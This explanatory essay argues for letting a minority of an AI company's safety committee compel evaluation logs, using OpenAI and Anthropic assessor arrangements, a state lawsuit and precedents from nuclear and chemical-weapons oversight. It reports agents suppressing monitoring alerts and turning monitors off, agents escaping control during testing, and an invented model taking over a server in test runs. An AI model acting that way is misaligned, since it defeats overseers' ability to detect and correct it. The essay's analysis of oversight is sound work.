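OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report on the attack, except a general description of the researchers' terms. The researchers could state whether the company had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they said it had not. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the models' written reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, the company allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

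Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A member of the company's own committee has less reason for such caution if the right to evidence does not depend on an invitation.

Other work for OpenAI in 2026 had tighter conditions. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what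 OpenAI had redacted.

A minority on the committee could easily ask for the material withheld from publication. OpenAI already has the 61-page report and the private report with more than 100 excerpts, and the members' duty of confidentiality would cover both. The committee may well have received both in full. If it received only the public versions, two members with a minority right could get the originals without any new investigation.

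### METR's access at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much wider access than OpenAI had given the three researchers. Under terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

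Anthropic said it cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can challenge them publicly without revealing the redacted information. The possibility of a public challenge gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. An assessor who can talk freely with staff may learn of a problem missing from the summaries and then know which records to read.

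Anthropic is creating three levels of access for its assessors, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is at the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic negotiated the generous terms at the highest level and chose the assessor that received them.

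A minority of Anthropic's directors might still want to see material that METR cannot, such as legal advice about an incident, which directors could normally read as joint clients of the company's lawyers. METR, however, has six people who can study the systems full time, which no director can do. Two worried directors would benefit most from the power to put a question to METR themselves, but the reported terms do not include it.

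### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. The table compares their main terms with those of the two earlier cases. The newsletter thezvi quotes long passages from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

| Assessor | Subject and access | Main limits |
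|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The models' behaviour during the Hugging Face attack; six days on site | About one week of data, which OpenAI selected; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices; access close to an employee's | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture; narrow redactions |
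| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Conversations only with approved staff; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run, although METR had proposed a broader survey |
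| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; about six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, each with a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

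A separate attestation rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor to finish a test sooner, Apollo would have to find a record of the change or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects the company from mistaken gossip. It is weaker than the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend, because readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something but perhaps not what it was.

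Critics think the limits will keep assessors from finding what they are looking for. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. These grounds are broad enough to cover most of what an assessor might request. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the grounds come from Apollo's own announcement. Mother Jones also quotes METR's view from October that assessors should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

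Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

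The agreements are still worth having. METR will set its own priorities within its one training run and can examine records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment in early 2027. It would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model, which is close to what a safety committee needs to know.

But as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If two committee members wanted to know why the July evaluations ran without monitors, they would have to ask the company. A minority right would let them compel the evidence without waiting for an assessor whose scope included the question, and would let them read what an assessor had to remove from its public report.

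### California's subpoenas

A state government, unlike a committee member, can demand records under threat of legal penalties, but California says it still received very little. In the state's complaint over the attack on Hugging Face, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says these messages described only selected incidents, and only in general terms.

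California's attorney general also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about, although it had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these claims. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the attorney general's office.

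If the allegations are accurate, the state had every formal power it needed to demand the evidence but still did not get it. Reducing the number of committee members needed to make a demand would not solve that problem. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as an incident, and a referee could settle that faster than a lawsuit.

The figure of 80 could be useful to a committee member because it implies that OpenAI has some way of counting these events, and therefore probably a list. A member could ask for that list, with the date of each event, the model involved and whether a monitor was running. If the majority saw no need for the list, a minority with the right to compel evidence could still obtain it. Staff could produce it in far less time than 80 investigation files, and members could use it to decide which files to request next.

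Monitoring alerts may also be an incomplete record of such events. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off. A member who asked only for the alerts could therefore miss the most important runs.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026, the week after OpenAI dismissed them, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise on or oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

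The three dispute this. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for that work, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Mikita Balesni had been discussing industry-wide commitments on monitoring with outside organisations. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers, senior executives and board members informed. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment and had asked the company to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes, according to the letter.

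They also deny being the source of a news article about models that would be harder to monitor. They mention rumours about a leaked board memo, which they say the company never raised with them. The two accounts differ partly on facts and partly on which rules applied at the time. Both could be checked against the company's records, which would include the written policies, the messages to METR and the email system's log of who opened what.

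OpenAI holds all these records, and the committee would be a natural body to examine them in confidence. It is not publicly known whether the committee has done so. If three of its five members preferred to leave staff discipline to management, the other two would need a minority right to see the file. The company could object that dismissals are a personnel matter and fall outside the committee's responsibility for safety and security. The two members could answer that one of the three dismissed employees had been helping outsiders investigate a safety failure. A right that covers only "evaluation records" would probably not settle that argument in the two members' favour.

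Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask the committee for a formal inquiry. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Balesni later recalled that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in their access, and had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all after Altman's promise.

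The dismissals could affect a minority's access to evidence even if OpenAI was fully justified. Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less in their regular meetings with committee members. Learning less informally, members would have more need of a formal right to records, but they would also find it harder to use because fewer people would tell them what to look for.

### What the public cannot see

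OpenAI appears in nearly all these cases partly because many outsiders have forced it to disclose information. Musk's lawsuit produced Sutskever's deposition and Kolter's testimony, and the attack on Hugging Face led to two technical reports and a state lawsuit. A company with fewer opponents in court could have the same problems with almost no public record of them. The only Anthropic case concerns an outside assessor and shows little about how the company's directors get information. The number of public disputes is therefore a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

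Many of the witnesses also have something at stake. Toner was defending a failed decision, Altman was defending his reputation, and Kolter was describing the work of a committee he chairs. The dismissed researchers want to clear their names, and California wants to win its case. The report on the Hugging Face attack gives the fullest account of its own weaknesses, but the company's decisions were outside its scope.

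Above all, the boards deliberate in secret. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has published no votes comparable to the German defence committee's public vote against confronting the Kunduz witnesses. None of the cases here includes a documented refusal by the majority of an AI oversight body to get evidence that a minority wanted. Such refusals may be rare, or they may leave no public record. No outside researcher is known to have had complete minutes from an AI company, like those Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach used to study Israeli boards.

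## How a workable rule could be written

OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU have not published a rule that lets a few members of an AI oversight body compel evidence, so anyone drafting one has to draw on other sources. Some provisions can come from parliaments and company law. Others can come from three bodies that oversee risky or sensitive technical work, because their members also have to judge dangers from papers that specialists prepare.

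### Three models from technical oversight

In the United States, a facility that experiments on animals must have a committee to review the experiments. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, requires at least three members, including a vet and someone with no other tie to the facility. Every member receives a list of proposed experiments and can read a written description of each. Any member can demand a review by the full committee, and the experiment then needs approval from a majority at a meeting with a quorum. If nobody demands one, a single member chosen by the chair can approve the experiment.

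One member can therefore make the others review an experiment but cannot block it alone. The quick procedure can be used only while no member objects. The University of Maryland Eastern Shore's *Policy governing Full Committee Review (FCR) and Designated Member Review (DMR)* applies the same principle to late changes. Members at a meeting can send a revised proposal to a single reviewer only if the whole committee has agreed in writing to such arrangements, and any member can still ask to see the revision or call for full review.

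The researcher whose work is under review supplies the written description, much as management supplies the two-page summary. The federal regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the committee to inspect the animal facilities every six months and to include any member who wants to take part. The committee's reports must include any minority views. However, the facility's chief executive appoints every member, and the regulation does not stop the chief executive from replacing a troublesome one.

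The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has five members, like the committee in the running example. Section 5841 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code gives each member "full access to all information relating to the performance of his duties or responsibilities", without requiring a vote or a second signature. But the chair runs the staff and the budget. A reorganisation in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, gave the chair more power and responsibility for keeping the other members "fully and currently informed".

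In October 2010 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told staff to stop work on a safety report about a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The agency's inspector general, Hubert Bell, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2011 that Jaczko had not been forthcoming with his colleagues about his plan. Because Jaczko controlled the flow of information, they were unsure whether they were hearing about everything they should decide. One commissioner proposed that the staff carry on, but the proposal needed a majority and two others chose not to vote. Bell also found that Jaczko had acted within his authority over the budget. Jaczko said the findings confirmed that he had followed the law, according to Deseret News' *NRC chief hid information, IG says*.

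On paper, each commissioner had a broader right to information than a quarter of the members of a German committee of inquiry. But section 5841 sets no deadline for access and names no one to settle disputes over it, and commissioners cannot ask to see a plan they do not know exists.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest procedure of the three. Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any one member state can demand an inspection of any place in another. The demand goes to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, and to the director-general of the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty. Preparations begin as soon as the demand contains the required details. The council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three quarters of all its members consider the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.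 The accusing and accused states cannot vote, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

This means that opponents of an inspection, rather than its supporters, have to gather the votes. Suppose a council has 40 members, all present. Under majority rule, a state that wanted an inspection would need 21 votes in favour, and every undecided member would make that harder. Under Article IX, opponents need 30 votes against it within 12 hours, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members abstain or are still waiting for instructions from home. In a committee of five, a three-quarters rule would require four votes to block a demand. If two members demand the logs and cannot vote on their own demand, the other three cannot stop it.

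The treaty took effect in 1997, but no state had used this power by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, and states may also be reluctant to accuse each other so openly. Nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a government determined to resist it.

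### A draft for a committee of five

The nine clauses below are an illustration. No company or government has adopted them, and the numbers in them are open to argument.

> **Clause 1 (Demands)** Any one member may demand a complete list of tests and incidents, and any existing record of a named test, incident or safety decision. Any two members may demand staff messages, interviews, a new test or a report by an outside assessor. Members may make a demand without a vote and whether or not a release is pending. It takes effect when the company receives it. The number of members required stays the same if the committee grows, and the right extends to the records of its subcommittees.

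Clause 1 is mainly meant to prevent agenda control. The demand goes straight to the company, so a chair cannot block it by leaving it off the agenda. One signature is enough to demand existing records because needless requests for them cost little, whereas needless audits would soon become expensive.

The fixed numbers prevent the company from diluting the minority by adding members. If the threshold were two fifths of the committee and the company added four friendly members, the two who want the logs would need two more signatures. With a fixed number they would need none, although a larger committee would also have more people who might make nuisance demands. The rule's last sentence stops the majority from moving the work to a subcommittee that excludes the dissenters.

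A request for staff messages needs two signatures because people who expect a hostile reader may stop writing down their doubts. Requiring the second signature protects only some of that candour.

> Clause 2, preservation. The company must keep every evaluation log for at least three years, including logs of crashed, repeated and abandoned runs, and must automatically record every edit and deletion. Once it receives a demand, it may not delete anything the demand might cover until the members or the referee agree.

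The obvious way to avoid handing over evidence is to delete it, but evidence can also be lost by accident, as it was when OpenAI rebuilt a server in July 2026. A duty to preserve evidence that began only with a demand would come too late in such cases. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on inspection procedure, requires a record similar to the record of deletions. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, even if the inspectors have not yet reached it.

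> **Clause 3 (Deadlines)** Members must receive the papers for a release at least eight working days before they vote on it. The company must produce existing records within three working days of a demand. If two members sign the demand, the committee may not vote on the release until they have had the records for two working days or ten working days have passed since the demand, whichever comes first. Only one demand may delay a release unless the referee allows more time. The company may take urgent steps to reduce a risk without waiting, but must report them to every member within two days.

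Both sides can use delay as a tactic. Management can send the logs after the vote, and a minority can keep asking for more files to stop a release it dislikes. Clause 3 lets one member read the evidence but requires two to delay a vote, and only for a limited time. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state only 108 hours, or four and a half days, to give inspectors access after they arrive, so three working days may not be as short as it sounds.

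The exception for urgent steps should let a company switch off a feature or install a fix the same night it discovers a dangerous flaw in a model its customers already use. Similarly, the NRC's reorganisation plan lets the chair act for the commission in an emergency and give the other members a full report afterwards. A company might try to pass off an ordinary release as urgent by claiming that the new model is safer than the old one. The referee could reject that claim if the new model also had more dangerous abilities.

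> Clause 4, refusals. The company may refuse to produce a record only if the record does not exist, is beyond the company's control, has no bearing on a model's safety, or cannot legally be shared. It may refuse a new test that would be dangerous or exceed the budget in clause 7. It may not refuse on grounds of secrecy, but it may propose conditions to protect a secret. If it withholds part of a record, it must say what is missing and offer another way to answer the members' question.

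This list serves the same purpose as the German court's short list of reasons for rejecting a minority's motion. It addresses secrecy claims. It also addresses narrowing, because management could no longer present 40 file headers as the logs. The last sentence comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve their concern some other way.

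Under the convention's annex, a state can protect secrets without refusing an inspection. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can also limit inspectors to a certain share of the buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. But it must try to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. An AI company could similarly mask working attack code or details of a model's design, and let members choose which runs to open. Legal advice would need a separate rule, because courts sometimes let a company withhold it from a director whose interests openly conflict with the company's.

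Critics may object that clause 4 permits fishing, meaning demands made in the hope of finding something, and to some extent it does. A member must name a test, incident or decision but need not give grounds for suspicion, because the grounds are often in the records. The list of tests makes this more manageable, since a member can look through it first and ask for two logs instead of two hundred.

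> **Clause 5, referee.** A member may take a refusal, an incomplete answer or a missed deadline to the referee, who must decide within three working days. The company must prove that its reason for refusing applies. The referee may read the records, set conditions for access and narrow an excessive demand. At least four of the five members must agree on the referee, who serves a fixed term and does no other work for the company. If they cannot agree, an outside arbitration body chooses one.

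Without clause 5, management could send a few pages and the majority could declare the demand met. Requiring four votes prevents three members from choosing a referee who suits them. The referee reads the records only to settle the dispute. In Germany's NSA inquiry, by contrast, a special investigator read the records in place of the members. To rule on evaluation logs in three days, the referee would also need a technical adviser, whom the company could pay but should not choose.

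> **Clause 6. Confidentiality.** Members read sensitive records in a secure room and may not copy them. They may discuss them with each other, the committee's staff and the referee, and may report a danger to a public authority where the law allows it. If a member leaks a record or has a stake in a competitor, the referee may restrict that member's access. Any employee may take a safety concern directly to any member.

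The most serious objection to giving members these records is that one careless reader could leak a method of attack. Still, a whole testing team can already open such a log, and the draft adds only a few readers: the five members, their technical adviser and, in a dispute, the referee and the referee's adviser. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to remind its inspectors of the penalties for improper disclosure, and a committee could do the same before each visit to the secure room. The referee decides on restrictions because management could otherwise silence a dissenter by alleging a leak.

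The last sentence of clause 6 also comes from the NRC's reorganisation plan, which lets any employee approach any commissioner about a critical safety problem that the agency is not properly addressing. This provision would have helped most in a case like Yucca Mountain, where commissioners did not know what to ask. It may also offset some of the loss of candour that the rest of the draft would cause.

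> **Clause 7, budget.** The company pays for a technical adviser who works only for the committee and sets aside $1 million a year for new tests, interviews and outside reports. Two members may spend up to half of that $1 million without a vote. If the referee finds that a member has abused the right, that member loses the power to sign demands for new evidence for up to six months.

Management can defeat a right to evidence by giving members files they cannot interpret and no help with them. The draft's cap of half a million dollars would pay for one limited audit, at about the middle of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, or for a little more computing than METR and Redwood used in six days at OpenAI. The cap also answers the objection about cost, because the company knows in advance the most that two members can spend. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can consider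 making a state that abuses its right to request an inspection pay some of the cost. The draft penalizes abuse with a suspension instead, because the risk of a large bill would also deter honest members.

Preparation costs money even if nobody makes a demand. The OPCW trains inspectors for challenge inspections and practises setting up a mobile laboratory. But by May 2025, 51 states had not met the treaty's requirement to tell it where inspectors could enter the country. A committee that waits for its first dispute before arranging a secure room and user accounts could easily use up the three days in clause 3.

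> **Clause 8 (Register)** The company must give written reasons for every refusal, redaction and missed deadline. The committee's secretary keeps a register of all demands, including informal and withdrawn ones, and of what the company produced. Every member may read the register and add a comment. The company publishes the yearly totals.

Clause 8 discourages small omissions that add up across answers without anyone keeping track. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, and the report goes to every member state. Yearly totals would reveal no secrets and would show researchers the informal requests that formal counts miss.

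> **Clause 9. Members and amendments.** Members serve a single five-year term, with one term ending each year. The company may remove a member earlier only if the referee finds serious misconduct, and making a demand is not misconduct. If a member leaves, any other member may take over that member's demands. A change to these clauses or to the committee's size needs four votes and the consent of an outside body. It does not affect demands already made.

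The tactic here is replacing dissenters. The NRC also has five-year terms that end one at a time, so whoever appoints members has to wait for vacancies to change the membership, but can still choose compliant successors. Clause 9 slows this tactic but cannot prevent it, so it matters who appoints the members as well as how they leave.

### Two demands under the draft

Suppose a company with these rules wants to release a new model in March 2027. The company, dates and results are invented.

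| Date | What happens | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The five members receive a two-page summary saying that the model passed its hacking test. They are due to vote on 12 March. | 3 |
| Tuesday 2 March | Two members demand a list of all runs of the test and every log. The company must stop deleting related files. | 1, 2 |
| Friday 5 March | Management pleads trade secrets and offers the headers of 40 log files. The two members go to the referee. | 4, 5 |
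| Tuesday 9 March | The referee orders the company to open the logs in a secure room. | 5, 6 |
| 10–11 March | The two members read the logs with the committee's technical adviser. | 6, 7 |
| Friday 12 March | They report to the other three and demand a new test. The referee lets the release wait until 26 March. | 1, 3 |

Management's concern is legitimate because the logs contain the instructions and software the company uses to get the best performance from its models. The referee lets management mask both, but management must mark each masked passage, and an engineer must be present to explain what kind of material it hides.

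The list shows 60 runs, not 40. In the first 20, the model could take up to 100 steps, and in three of them it took over the main server. A staff member had set this batch aside because the test plan specified a limit of 30 steps. The company then ran the test 40 more times with the lower limit, and the model never finished in time. The summary covered only those 40 runs, so it left out the three failures without anyone having to lie. The headers would not have revealed them either, because management offered headers only for the later runs.

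In the new test, which allows 100 steps with the monitor on, the model takes over the server in 4 of 20 runs, and the monitor raises an alert each time. On 26 March the committee votes four to one to approve the release, on condition that the monitor stays on whenever customers use the model. The demand delays the decision by two weeks. Under majority rule, the committee would probably have approved the model on 12 March without seeing the logs or setting that condition.

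Another release is due in May, and a different member, who is secretly helping a competitor, tries to exploit the rule. The papers arrive on Monday 26 April for a vote on Friday 7 May. The day before the vote, the member, acting alone, demands every record about the new model, all staff messages about it, the code used to train it and an outside audit.

The audit and the messages need a second signature, so the company can ignore those parts of the demand. The vote takes place as planned because one signature cannot delay it. The company objects that "every record" does not name a test and that the training code has no bearing on safety. The referee narrows the demand to the list of tests and the logs of the final hacking test, which the member may read in the secure room with the model's design masked. If the company can show a link to the competitor, the referee can bar the member from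 reading even those. The dispute takes a few days of staff time.

The member could do more harm by persuading an unsuspecting colleague to sign. Together they could delay the release by ten working days and spend $500,000. Until someone discovered the link, the member could also memorise useful details from the logs. The limits on hostile members also restrict honest ones. An honest member who first notices a problem the day before a vote must find one colleague to sign that day, or the vote will go ahead.

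### Which document makes the right last

In the March example, the company obeyed the referee, but a real company might refuse, and the three members who did not want the logs might try to abolish the rule before the files arrived. The outcome would depend on where the rule is written.

The simplest place for the rule is a resolution of the committee, but a majority that can pass a resolution can normally repeal it. Clause 9 requires four votes for an amendment, but if clause 9 is only part of a resolution, three members could repeal it and then the other clauses. The German opposition had the same problem in 2014, because its temporary rights depended on rules of procedure that the Bundestag could change at any time. A committee resolution also cannot impose duties on the company, which is a separate organisation if the committee belongs to a parent nonprofit, as OpenAI's does.

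| Clause | Where to put it | What that document adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, demands | Charter and contract | The charter sets the number of signatures, and the contract obliges the company to answer |
| 2, preservation | Contract, ideally backed by statute | A statute can punish people who destroy records |
| 3, deadlines | Charter and contract | The charter can stop the committee from voting early, and the contract sets the company's deadlines |
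| 4 and 5, refusals and referee | Contract | The company agrees in advance to accept the referee's decisions |
| 6, confidentiality | Contract with each member, and statute | Outside experts take on a duty of secrecy, and a statute can protect employees who speak to members |
| 7, budget | Contract | The committee can claim the money even if management wants to cut it |
| 8, register | Resolution for the register, contract for written reasons | The committee can keep its own records but cannot make the company explain itself |
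| 9, members and amendments | Charter | A committee majority cannot change it alone |

If the contract is between a nonprofit and its company, two outvoted members cannot sue to enforce it unless it gives each member that right. The two parties could also agree to weaken it, which would be easy where most directors sit on both boards. The outside body in clause 9 should therefore have to consent to changes in the contract as well as the charter. That body could be a state attorney general or an independent foundation, if it was willing to take on the job.

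A charter can protect a member's place on the committee but may not protect their seat on the company's board. At OpenAI, for example, other shareholders can vote out some directors. If a committee member is also a director, their committee term should therefore continue even if shareholders remove them from the board.

A statute has the advantage that neither the committee nor the company can repeal it, and all three models from technical oversight have the force of law. Even a treaty may need national law to enforce it. According to the Department of Commerce's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* (2023), if the owner of an American facility does not consent to a challenge inspection, the inspection takes place under a criminal warrant. A law on AI oversight would likewise have to specify who can order a company to open its systems when it refuses.

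American law has also become a less reliable protection against removal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The permitted causes were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026), the same words that section 5841 uses to protect members of the NRC. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

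The ruling is about the president's power over federal agencies, so it does not prevent a company or a nonprofit from promising its committee members secure terms. But if Congress created a federal commission to oversee AI developers, clause 9 might not protect its members from losing their seats for using their enforceable right to every log.
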